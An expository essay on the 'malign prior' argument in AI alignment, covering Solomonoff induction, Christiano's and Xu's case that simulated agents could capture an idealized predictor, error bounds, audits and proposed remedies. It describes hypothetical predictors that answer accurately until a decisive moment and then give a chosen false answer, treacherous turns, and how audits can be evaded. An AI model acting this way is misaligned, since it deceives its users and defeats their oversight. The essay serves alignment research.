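# Malign priors as a hazard for alignment schemes built on idealized predictors

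## Predictors, priors and the argument that a prior can be malign

A prior is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a prior is called malign if it favours hypotheses containing agents with their own goals. If those hypotheses get enough weight, a system that only predicts can still return an answer that one of these agents chose in order to influence the person who asked. The idea goes back to a 2016 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, "What does the universal prior actually look like?". It matters for safety because many proposals for safe AI depend on a very good predictor.

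Predictors are attractive because they need not have any aims in the world but can still be useful in many ways. People can use a predictor to imitate a human, so that forecasts of what the person would say replace the person's own slow work. They can ask it questions without giving it any power to act. They can also have it continue documents, including documents from a world that never existed. Some researchers hope to extract its latent knowledge, meaning facts the system has worked out that a human observer would miss. Others want it to guide a cautious agent by forecasting what an action would lead to or what a trusted human would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a recent design in which a predictor estimates the consequences of actions and a guardrail provides most of the safety.

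Discussions of these schemes often start by assuming an idealized predictor, a system that outputs the predictions a Bayesian reasoner would make with a very broad set of hypotheses and ample computing power.

### Mixtures of hypotheses and the universal prior

Picture a predictor that watches a sequence of zeros and ones and states, before each new bit, how probable a 1 is. (Text and camera images both reduce to bits, so the setting is less narrow than it looks.) A hypothesis, or world model, is a program or model that assigns probabilities to those observations. The predictor holds many hypotheses at once and forecasts the next bit by averaging their forecasts in proportion to their weights. When the bit arrives, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. The name for this is a Bayesian mixture,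 and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes it as

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x)

where x is the sequence so far, μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to it, and w(i) is the prior weight of that hypothesis. The forecast for a further bit b is ξ(xb) / ξ(x).

Suppose one hypothesis gives each 1 a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and both start with equal weight. After ten 1s, the first outweighs the second by about 357 to 1, and the mixture's forecast is very close to 0.9. Now suppose two hypotheses have given the same probability to everything so far and differ only about tomorrow. However much past data there is, the ratio of their weights stays the same, so their prior weights alone determine which of them dominates tomorrow's forecast. The worry about malign priors is based on this fact.

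In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving a program of n bits a prior weight of about 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal version that numbers all the hypotheses in a standard list and gives hypothesis i the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i.

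The universal prior weights programs only by length, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe to print its next bit has the same weight as a fast program of equal length. Length depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. There is therefore a family of universal priors. Each machine can imitate any other using a fixed number of extra bits, but that number can be large, and Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence the choice of machine can change the probability by any factor.

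Including every computable process in the mixture makes its forecasts reliable. If any of these processes generates the data, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and theorems also bound their total error.

No computer can run such a predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If some program converged to the right forecasts on every computable sequence, we could build a new sequence by running that program at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The new sequence would be computable, since a program can produce it, but the original program would never converge to the right forecasts on it, which contradicts the assumption. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist or AI system could therefore use the universal prior itself, although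 computable approximations to it exist. Anything that researchers prove about the ideal predictor needs a further argument before it applies to a real system.

### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu gives the fullest exposition in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which considers how the universal prior would predict what a person types next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the universe from the beginning of time and then picks out the keystrokes. The second program may well be shorter, because the initial conditions of the universe are probably simpler than those of the Earth, though picking out the keystrokes will take a complicated procedure. Either program could serve as the intended hypothesis, the one that describes the process the user wants to predict. But the universal prior also contains programs that simulate a completely different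 universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. These programs output what the person types in the inhabitants' simulation.

Xu uses a comparison from programming to explain how such a detour could be the shortest route. In a hypothetical version of the language Python, the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python code between quotation marks and add the command that executes it. If the tenfold language had some security property that ordinary Python lacks, the short programs would all bypass it.

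Christiano's argument says that the universal prior has a detour of this sort, and that it leads through agents.

1. Short programs describe whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off under a few fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted it into anything from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language.

2. Some of these universes contain agents, that is, beings with preferences who plan. Evolution is a simple regularity and probably turns up in many places, and a program pays nothing for the time that evolution takes. As the universe runs on, its agents spread and control more of it.

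3. Some of the agents want to influence whoever uses the prior. They study their own physics, find that it is simple, and conclude that a program describing their universe must carry noticeable weight. Anyone elsewhere who makes decisions with the universal prior is then acting partly on what they do. It need not be a popular project: if a civilization takes it up with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, Christiano counts that as a cost of about 10 bits.

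4. The agents look for the places where their universe meets the output. A program that simulates a universe must also specify what to print, for instance the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. The agents work out which read-out rules are shortest and write their message there, in many places at once if that is cheap.

5. They write a sequence that matches a real user's data. To do this they estimate where someone is using the prior for an important decision and what that user will have observed. While the copy stays accurate, the program keeps pace with the best hypotheses. At a decisive moment the agents print something else, which they have chosen for its effect on the user.

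6. The resulting program may be shorter than the intended hypothesis. The intended hypothesis has to specify the observer's place in the universe (which planet, which keyboard, starting when) and this takes many bits. The agents' program needs only the physics, a starting state and a read-out rule, because the agents do the work of finding a user.

The last step rests on what Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update. The agents can ignore any observer who is not making an important decision, or whose version of the universal prior makes the agents' own universe look complicated. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these factors give the agents an advantage of some 30 to 40 bits, each of which doubles their weight. Christiano thinks a plain program would need far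 more bits to include the same condition ("an observer who is deciding something important with this prior") without the agents, because it would have to spell out the prior, whereas the agents' program only has to describe a simple universe in which somebody eventually thinks of it.

Xu also estimates the length of such a hypothesis at 10 to 1,000 bytes, including about 4 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the read-out rule. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain. He cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, but both are far simpler than a civilization. He compares the total with the information in the observations that would single out a user making an important decision with a particular version of the prior, which he puts at a million bytes or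 more. The hypothesis with agents would be far shorter than that, but it has to compete with the intended hypothesis, for which he gives no byte count.

A malign hypothesis is one containing agents who choose its predictions to influence whoever uses the predictor. Capture occurs when malign hypotheses hold enough posterior weight, meaning weight after updating on the data, to decide a prediction that someone relies on. Suppose the intended hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify and a malign one takes 990, and both have given the same probabilities to all the data so far. The malign hypothesis then outweighs the intended one by 1,024 to 1, however long the record of good predictions. If the intended hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on an important question and the malign one gives it 0.01, a mixture of the two with these weights gives about 0.01.

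Xu argues that a program needs no extra code to predict well and then stop predicting well. The agents inside it decide to deviate in the same way that they decide everything else, and their decisions follow from the physics and starting state that the program already contains. This is a reply to the natural objection that the switch must make the program longer than one that simply predicts well. Another objection is that agents arrive late in a universe's history, after the simplest read-out rules have already produced a long stretch of output that no one could control. That is true, but a program that reads a keyboard on Earth also has to begin at some late and particular time, so both programs need extra length to specify when to start.

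Xu doubts that agents from different universes would cancel each other out by wanting different things. A program's weight falls so steeply with its length that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and civilizations with different values will care about different decisions. He reads the argument as closer to an existence claim, because it requires only one suitable universe that is simple relative to its competitors, however many other universes have inhabitants who don't care about influencing the prior.

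The agent influencing the predictor could also be a future AI, not just an inhabitant of a toy universe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a predictor that gives weight to the simulation hypothesis, the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulator and not from the world they seem to show. A future AI could run many simulations of that predictor to push its predictions almost anywhere.

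Commentators disagree about how much weight malign hypotheses carry. Michael Cohen has objected that agents inside a program cannot observe what the program prints, so they cannot deliberately steer it. Christiano answered that they need only cover more of the likely read-out rules than an ordinary camera happens to cover. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asks how beings with limited computing power could reason about an uncomputable prior, or influence the practical substitutes for it, which would favour fast programs over slow simulations of universes. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives the argument more credence than he once did but keeps many reservations. Commentators also disagree about whether a good reasoner in the predictor's position should reach the same conclusions.

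### Malign priors and goals learned in training

A malign prior is a different problem from a trained model acquiring a goal of its own, though the two are easy to confuse. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines the second problem. It considers when a learned model will itself be an optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve some objective, and how that objective will differ from the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. An idealized predictor with a malign prior has not acquired a goal. It may apply Bayes' rule without error and report the correct weighted average, and the goals belong to agents that some of its hypotheses describe.

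The remedies differ for the same reason. A better training method might stop a network from picking up a goal, but it would not fix a malign prior. If Christiano is right, a system that approximates the universal prior more closely may be more exposed to malign hypotheses.

People nonetheless discuss the two together because the arguments are similar. According to *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021), an algorithm's built-in biases in both cases favour agents who seek power. These agents predict the training data correctly to stick around, then turn treacherous when deployment changes the situation. A more direct link is that, as Xu notes, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training implicitly prefers some solutions over others and so acts as a prior.

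The classification of malign priors is unsettled. Alignment researchers commonly distinguish outer alignment, choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, getting a trained system to pursue the chosen objective. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* classifies malign priors as an inner alignment problem. A commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* (2021) disagrees, arguing that an objective specifies what people want only in combination with a prior. On that view, a malign prior is a flaw in the specification, and even a system that carried out the specification perfectly would have the flaw.

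## Why a predictor that is almost always right can still be captured

The convergence theorems do not fully answer Christiano. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a universal mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities even if an adversary picked the program that generates the data. A malign hypothesis that forecasts badly loses its weight along the way. But convergence concerns the long run, and the theorems that quantify it limit only the sum of the predictor's errors, not when they occur or how much each one harms the people who relied on the forecast.

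### A limit on the total error

Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. Even the true probabilities incur some loss (1 bit per toss for a fair coin), so the useful quantity is the excess loss, which is the predictor's total loss minus the total that the true hypothesis would have incurred on the same data.

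Sterkenburg proves the standard bound in two steps. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the truth's own contribution, w μ(x), where w is the truth's prior weight. So ξ(x) is at least w μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μ(x) ≤ log₂(1/w)

The left side is the excess log-loss. Since the inequality holds for every sequence, it also holds for the expected loss. But it requires realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses and has non-zero prior weight.

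Suppose the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify. Its prior weight is then about 2^(−1,000), and the mixture may incur up to 1,000 bits of excess loss over all time. If the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 2^(−10) when the true hypothesis gives it a probability of nearly 1, that confident error adds about 10 bits of excess loss. The bound therefore allows about 100 such errors. Over a million questions, 100 errors is an accuracy of 99.99 percent, but one of them may be enough to cause a disaster.

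Milder errors can be more numerous. On a deterministic sequence of bits, every forecast that gives the actual bit a probability below one half adds more than 1 bit of log loss, so there can be nearly 1,000 such forecasts. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that anyone with limited time has no guarantee of fewer than m errors if the shortest program for the data is longer than m bits.

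The allowance shrinks as the mixture incurs excess loss. By Bayes' rule, the truth's posterior weight is w μ(x)/ξ(x), so each bit of excess loss doubles that weight. A mixture that has already lost 990 of the 1,000 bits gives the truth a weight of 2^(−10) and can lose at most 10 more, which is still enough for one confident error. A long period without excess loss does not shrink the allowance, because the truth's weight does not change.

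Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that total bounds "say nothing about the nth prediction itself". They also show that, on deterministic computable data, the probability the universal mixture gives to a wrong bit at step n is at most C · 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. The factor C does not depend on n, but it depends on how complex the data are. It is small for an endless run of 1s, which makes the guarantee good, but the guarantee is very weak for complex data such as a human's answers to questions.

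Past data can greatly shrink the error allowance. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, a sequence repeats one image that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is proportional to that million, but after the predictor has seen the image once, the bound on future errors is tiny. In general, this future bound grows with the information about the true process that is missing from the past data, plus K(n). For a typical n near a million, K(n) alone is about 20 bits, which is enough for several confident errors.

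Limiting the computing power does not change the form of these results. *From SLT to AIT* proves similar bounds for programs with limited time and memory, and for a Bayesian mixture over all the parameter settings of a neural network. For programs, the mixture's total error cannot exceed that of any efficient program in it by more than the program's length in bits. For a network, if one part in 2^k of the parameter space gives nearly the same forecasts as a good predictor, the mixture's total error can exceed that predictor's by at most about k bits, plus a small tolerance for each forecast. Neither bound assumes that new inputs resemble old ones, which is unusual for learning theory, but both still limit only the total error, not the error on any one forecast.

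### A hypothesis that deviates once

If a hypothesis agrees with the intended one on all past data and differs from it only on the next question, the odds between the two are still the prior odds. Under the universal prior, these odds depend only on their difference in length.

If the deviating hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the intended one, its odds are 1 to 2^20, about one in a million, and it hardly affects the forecast. If it is 5 bits shorter, its odds are 32 to 1 and it holds about 97 percent of their combined weight. Suppose the deviating hypothesis gives the right answer a probability near zero. The mixture then gives the right answer a probability of about 3 percent. The predictor has been fully captured on the one question that mattered, but when the truth comes out it loses only about 5 bits of an allowance of 1,000.

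One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* trusted a computable version of the predictor because of its error bounds. Another replied that hypotheses with goals of their own also have very low average error, so they stay well below the bound and can choose when to make deliberate mistakes. This commenter floated paying $400 for a post showing how the bounds could rule out such hypotheses. The second commenter is right that the bound allows these mistakes, but it does not settle whether such hypotheses have enough prior weight to affect the predictor's output this way.

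Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case, in which a hypothesis controls an agent without ever making a wrong forecast about what happens. The agent is AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the greatest expected reward. They fix an arbitrary policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and define a hypothesis that copies the forecasts of an ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the hypothesis predicts zero reward from then on. They then build a new universal mixture that gives this hypothesis more weight than the ordinary mixture, for example 100 to 1. Those odds never change while the agent follows the policy, because both make the same forecasts about what it will see. As long as the expected reward from following the policy is more than 1 percent of the maximum, the agent keeps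 following it and never collects the evidence that would refute the prediction of zero reward. Leike and Hutter chose the hypothesis's weight by hand, so the theorem proves that some universal priors are this bad, not that a natural one would be.

### Why the moment is expensive to specify

Most hypotheses that deviate once are harmless because they are too long. The obvious way to write one is to copy the intended program and add an exception that gives the opposite answer at question n. The added length includes a description of n, which takes about 30 bits for a typical n near a billion. The prior therefore gives the modified program about one billionth of the weight it gives the intended program.

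Rathmanner and Hutter show that a universal predictor given only 1s assigns slightly more probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, because round numbers have shorter descriptions. Both probabilities are negligible, and there is no particular reason for an important question to fall on a round number.

A programmer could replace the number with a condition, so that the program deviates when someone is about to rely on its answer for an important decision. The code would then have to define an important decision, recognize one in a stream of bits, and work out which false answer would serve the purpose. All of this makes the program longer than the intended one, so a copy with an exception still gets less weight in the prior than the original.

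So the malign argument needs a program that does not contain the intended one. In Christiano's version, the agents find the moment through their own research, without making the program longer. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* gives his most concrete account of this research. The agents study simulated civilizations to learn who uses such predictors and for which decisions, and weight the cases by how much they would gain from corrupting each forecast. To save resources, they might commit to the project with a probability of only 1 percent, which penalizes their hypothesis by about 7 bits.

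A critic in the same exchange answers that such penalties add up. Agents who cannot learn how their universe produces output have little reason to act on a guess about it. If every stage needs a few more bits to override what sensible agents would do, the agents' planning contributes little to the explanation, and specifying the important moment directly might take just as few bits. A hypothesis that is 5 bits ahead of the intended one holds 97 percent of their combined weight, but if it loses 7 bits, its share falls to 20 percent.

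Wyeth raises a further difficulty for the agents. Moments that are simple to specify must become rarer over time, because a description of k bits can single out only about 2^k moments. A predictor that passes many of them without incident should learn that it is not in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes. Wyeth expects this to take a long time, though, because the length of the description grows so slowly (doubling the length of the record adds about one bit). He grants that the possibility of intervention could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important moments.

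### Which uses of a predictor are exposed

Log-loss weights all questions equally, even though some matter more to the people asking them. Suppose a predictor makes 100 errors in a million answers, and one of the million questions is critical. If the errors fall at random, the chance that the predictor gets the critical question wrong is 1 in 10,000. If agents inside a hypothesis choose where one of the errors falls, the predictor is certain to get that question wrong. Average accuracy is 99.99 percent in both cases, so high average accuracy does not by itself make the worst case safe.

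How much this matters depends on the use. Four features make a use exposed.

1. A single output can do great harm. Someone who asks for the design of a more powerful AI system and then builds it may have no second chance. Someone who asks for a film recommendation can lose an evening.

2. Nobody checks the output before using it. If a company runs the predictor's code on its servers as soon as it arrives, the first sign of trouble is the damage. A proof in a formal language is much less exposed, since a small program can verify every step. Forecasts about options that the user then rejects are the worst placed, because no outcome ever arrives to test them. Leike and Hutter note that even AIXI learns to predict the consequences only of the actions it takes.

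3. The important moment can be recognized from inside a hypothesis. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that agents could look for worlds whose inhabitants ask a predictor outright for a blueprint of a safe superintelligence, in which case the wording of the question marks the occasion. A forecast of one town's electricity demand, which turns out to matter only because of a later accident, carries no such mark.

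4. An error at that moment brings no correction in time. Wyeth argues that learning starts as soon as events depart from the forecast, for instance when simulators fail to keep a promise. Another commenter answers that this may be too late, because a user who expected a reward for obedience may already have handed over all power to get it. Threats may stay credible for longer than promises, as Wyeth also observes, since a threat may come due only for those who disobey. With a weather forecast, the correction arrives the next day.

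A use that lacks even one of these features is much safer. A dangerous design is less of a worry if engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone builds it, and an unchecked answer matters little if it can do only minor harm. A good record on past data is even less reassuring when the user supplies unusual evidence, since the hypotheses may not have been tested on anything like it.

### What audits and practice can do

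In a random audit, the user checks a random sample of the answers by other means and gives the correct answers to the predictor as data. If the user audits one answer in ten, a hypothesis that gives 50 false answers has about a 0.5 percent chance of going undetected, while one that gives a single false answer has a 90 percent chance. A clean record also proves little about rare errors. If 1,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 0.3 percent, which would still allow about 3,000 errors in a million answers.

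An audit that checks the false answer sharply lowers the odds of the hypothesis behind it. If the hypothesis with odds of 32 to 1 in its favour gave the correct answer a probability of 1 percent, and the intended hypothesis gave it 99 percent, the odds fall to about 1 to 3 once the predictor learns the correct answer. Agents who cannot tell which answers the user will audit therefore risk most of their influence whenever they deviate. Erasing an answer before anyone reads it can serve as such an audit.

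Random checks help only if they cover important questions as well as routine ones and happen before anyone uses the answer. That is often impossible, since people tend to ask a predictor questions they cannot answer themselves. If the user audits only questions with known answers, agents who can recognize those questions will answer them correctly and lose nothing.

Practice on easy questions has a similar limit. It removes hypotheses that are wrong about ordinary matters, which makes the predictor far more accurate because most wrong hypotheses are of this sort. But if two hypotheses agree on a million easy questions, their odds stay at 32 to 1. A good record in practice is evidence that a hypothesis is competent, but not that it is benign, since a malign hypothesis is competent too.

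A bound on total error does limit harm when the real decisions are small and frequent. Suppose a shop uses yes-or-no forecasts to decide what to stock each day, no wrong forecast can cost it more than $100, and the predictor receives every outcome before the next decision. If the truth is a deterministic program of 1,000 bits, the predictor favours the wrong answer fewer than 1,000 times, so its errors cost less than $100,000 in total, no matter who chose when they would occur. Some designs try to get a comparable guarantee for riskier decisions by having the system ask a human for help. The shop's guarantee does not apply to a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to switch on a new AI system, because the first error may be irreversible.

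## Whether capture is a mistake or a correct inference

A malign hypothesis may capture a forecast because the prior gave that hypothesis too much weight. But the predictor may instead have reasoned correctly about its own situation, in which case a better prior would not help. Its users would have to ask it for something other than its best forecast, or stop it from reasoning about who produces its observations.

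### An oracle that reasons correctly

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, uses a story to argue that capture is a correct inference. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each decision they might make. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The government asks the oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in. The demands are unjust, and by any normal calculation humanity would win the war. The oracle still forecasts more approval for giving in, and it reaches this forecast in five steps.

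1. It is cheap to simulate an oracle at a pivotal moment, because the simulation need contain only the oracle and its observations. There could be millions of such simulations for every real moment, so the oracle is probably in one.

2. Whoever runs the simulations has a reason to. A natural one is to influence real oracles, which cannot tell that they are real and will therefore predict whatever the simulators would show them.

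3. The oracle estimates which civilizations would do this and what they value. In the story, the aliens' values turn out to be more common among them than human values.

4. Such simulators would show an approving President if humanity gave in and a disapproving one if it went to war.

5. The oracle was asked for the most likely observations, so it reports these.

How probable the simulation must be to change the forecast depends on how many simulators side with the aliens. Suppose that in the real world the President would approve with a probability of 90 percent after a war and 30 percent after giving in, and that simulators always show the result that favors their side. If they all side with the aliens, giving in has the better forecast once the probability of being in a simulation exceeds 37.5 percent. If 60 percent side with the aliens and 40 percent with humanity, the threshold rises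 to 75 percent. If they are evenly split, war has the better forecast however probable the simulation is.

The philosopher David Chalmers puts the probability that we live in a simulation at about 25 percent, and Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues against taking the possibility seriously at all. On either view, war would remain the more likely outcome in this example. Matolcsi's oracle assigns a much higher probability to being in a simulation because it is an oracle at a pivotal moment, and simulators would most want to simulate such oracles.

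Several commenters dispute step 3, arguing that beings with almost any values could have a reason to run simulations, so the oracle learns nothing about what its simulators want. One asks why the simulators could not be humans who won the war and now want to undo the capture. Matolcsi grants that the step is speculative, but he expects a superintelligent AI to learn at least something about simulators' values. He also argues that all simulators share an interest in humanity ceding power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves those values. An even split over the aliens would not protect against this shared interest.

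Matolcsi's story doesn't need a universal prior. Matolcsi uses one only for an infinite universe, where the claim that simulated moments outnumber real ones has no meaning until someone assigns weights to the moments. The universal prior weights each moment by the length of the description needed to specify its universe and the moment within it, with shorter descriptions getting more weight. A single simulation may then outweigh the real moments if it runs somewhere that is easy to describe. The objection that nobody can compute the universal prior matters less here, since the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what other civilizations do.

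People and the oracle can disagree without either making an error. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer on the border asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a valid point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. But Matolcsi thinks the simulators could exploit the decision even if the oracle shared the farmer's probabilities, because simulating all of Earth would still take few resources compared with what they stand to gain.

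He thinks the bigger mistake was asking for probabilities. A real decision about the border affects a large part of the universe, while a simulated one affects only what the simulators have set aside for it. People should therefore weight each possible situation by how much depends on their decision there. If there are a million simulations for every real decision, and the real decision matters a billion times as much as each simulated one, the real case outweighs all the simulations combined by 1,000 to 1, even though it is very improbable.

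Matolcsi himself says probably none of this matters in the intermediate term, and he agrees with a commenter that training would not produce such an oracle.

### Whether other designs have the same problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, thinks the problem arises in most realistic AI designs. Any capable AI has to model a world far more complex than itself. It can't simulate that world in full, so it must reason about it abstractly, which can include reasoning about who might be simulating the AI. Replacing the universal prior with one that favours fast programs, or with a neural network, would not avoid the problem, because these also favour simple explanations.

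Kosoy does name a feature that designers could remove, which is that the reasoner is Cartesian. A reasoner is Cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and outputs, as though it stood outside the world. Such a reasoner has to explain why it has the observations of an important oracle and not those of a milkmaid or a clump of water. Kosoy calls the part of a hypothesis that locates the observer a bridge rule, and this rule is shorter if simulators pick out important oracles.

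One sceptic told Kosoy he could not imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95 percent confidence. She replied that this was because nobody yet knows the relevant theory, and asked him to imagine that the theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. Such an explanation would make the inference compelling, but none exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, treats this as a security problem. Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers want and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of this AI that the most probable cause of the keystrokes is the superintelligence. It might not need to run the simulations, because the harm comes from the AI's own model of what a distant superintelligence would do.

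Yudkowsky recommends trying to stop any AI that is not meant to be fully autonomous from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. He also suggests alarms that go off when it starts to, and checks that depend on a direct input, such as a switch. People can still press the switch even if a distant superintelligence changes what the AI believes about its programmers.

### The case that the fault is in the prior

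Wyeth used to think that there was no attack, because if a good prior gives serious weight to simulators, then the people who use it should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains that he gave this up because people know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it and has to run on something, such as a brain or a computer, and the universal prior leaves this out. The universal prior does not favor observations that reach a predictor of this kind over observations from the inside of a star, so a hypothesis has to use bits to specify that the observations come from a robot's sensors. A hypothesis that involves simulators avoids most of those bits, but a reasoner that took its own physical existence for granted would not need them in the first place.

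Wyeth compares this with an argument for God. Someone who finds it surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock might infer a creator who personally cares about thinking beings. He now believes that the universal prior gives such an argument more weight than people might, because it starts from the same misplaced surprise.

Wyeth doubts that the attack works, because he can't tell whether the simulators' universe takes more bits to describe than the predictor's place in ours. The simulators might also have to coordinate with rivals they can hardly reason about. He guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes at length, is less reassured. If the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours but a different starting state, each of a trillion simulations could weigh about as much as the real world. The simulators could also stop each simulation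 some time after they intervene and start a fresh one from an undisturbed copy, so that their combined weight would not decline as the predictor accumulates normal observations.

John Wentworth counts the prior as part of the specification and places the fault in the task that people set. His comment on Abram Demski's *Formal inner alignment prospectus* imagines a Dr Nefarious, who lives in the same world as the predictor and wants to manipulate anyone who models him. Someone asks the predictor what Dr Nefarious will do. He controls what the correct answer is and can use it to manipulate the person who asked, but if the predictor gives an incorrect answer, it has failed. The person can avoid this only by not asking, but may need the answer to make a good decision. Wentworth concludes that malign agents are a sign that people have not worked out what they want from the predictor.

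A better prior would not solve the Dr Nefarious problem, because he is real and the forecast about him is true. Matolcsi similarly complains that people asked for the wrong quantity. Demski accepts that the example shows a badly chosen task, but answers that the malign prior problem needs its own solution, however it is classified. He doubts that choosing the right task would by itself remove such agents from the prior.

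### Induction without a bridge rule

Kosoy's own remedy is to give up Cartesian hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) defines an agent whose hypotheses each describe both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The agent locates itself in a universe by checking whether its own program is running there, so a hypothesis does not need a separate rule for where the observations come from.

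Ordinary probabilities are not enough to ask whether the universe is running a particular program. If an agent already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, the answer for that sum is trivially yes. The question is meaningful only if the agent is uncertain about the program's result in a way that no single probability expresses. Infra-Bayesianism represents this uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel developed it for agents whose true environment may lie outside every hypothesis they can consider, as the podcast AXRP (2021) explains.

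Some invented figures show how physicalism is meant to remove the simulators' advantage. Suppose our universe takes 400 bits to describe and the predictor's place in it another 300, while the simulators' universe takes 450 bits and their read-out rule 100. A Cartesian reasoner compares 700 bits with 550 and favours the simulators by 150 bits. A physicalist compares only the universes, 400 bits with 450, and favours ours by 50. On this simplified count, though, simulators whose universe took 350 bits would still win, because physicalism doesn't remove the advantage of simpler physics.

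Kosoy also suspects, but has not proved, that physicalists with the same goals would reach the same beliefs, which would remove the difference between the farmer and the oracle. A critic of an alignment scheme she built on physicalism doubted that any procedure could filter out every attack, given how many kinds there are. Kosoy replied that cryptographers have protocols that resist all attacks, even though the range of possible attacks is vast.

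In its original form, infra-Bayesian physicalism did not allow an agent to prefer that a computation not run, so the agent could not object to a program that contains suffering. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection and reported little progress on the theory's open problems. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions that remove this restriction.

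### What the 2025 theorems prove

Two papers from 2025 study agents that model themselves as part of their world, though neither uses Kosoy's theory. AIXI treats itself as separate from its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a variant of AIXI that applies the universal prior to its own actions as well as its observations. They test it in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the variant never reliably learns this rule.

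The failure occurs because the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one, since some programs stop printing. If the variant rescales them to sum to one, it eventually learns every computable deterministic environment. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the sequence of actions, which the agent might never choose itself.

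*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more, for agents that also predict their own actions. The true universe contains these agents, which makes it hard to ensure that it is among their hypotheses, a condition called realizability. The paper ensures this with an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and sometimes answers at random to avoid paradox. The agents' forecasts then converge to the truth. Several such agents that plan far enough ahead eventually come close to making the best choices by their own beliefs. Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to do so, even with realizability. No computer can run these agents, they must all share the same oracle, and any practical approximation will probably break realizability.

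Neither result limits the weight of malign hypotheses. Both papers prove only long-run convergence, which does not rule out one decisive error. The hypotheses in both papers are also still programs that output the agent's own history of actions and observations, so simulators keep their advantage in locating that history within a universe.

### Telling a predictor to ignore simulators

A simpler proposal is to stipulate that the predictor is not in a simulation. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggests designing the oracle to optimize only for giving accurate answers to its makers in the base universe, the one nobody simulates. If its makers live there, the oracle loses no accuracy that matters to them. If they live in a simulation, it will fail to predict the simulators' interventions, but by Matolcsi's weighting these errors matter little, because much less depends on a simulated decision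 than on one in the base universe.

Yudkowsky's broader ban would limit the predictor more. A predictor that never models distant superintelligences can't answer questions about what other advanced civilizations might do, and the Dr Nefarious case shows that such questions sometimes matter. The ban also wouldn't stop Dr Nefarious, since he is neither distant nor a simulator.

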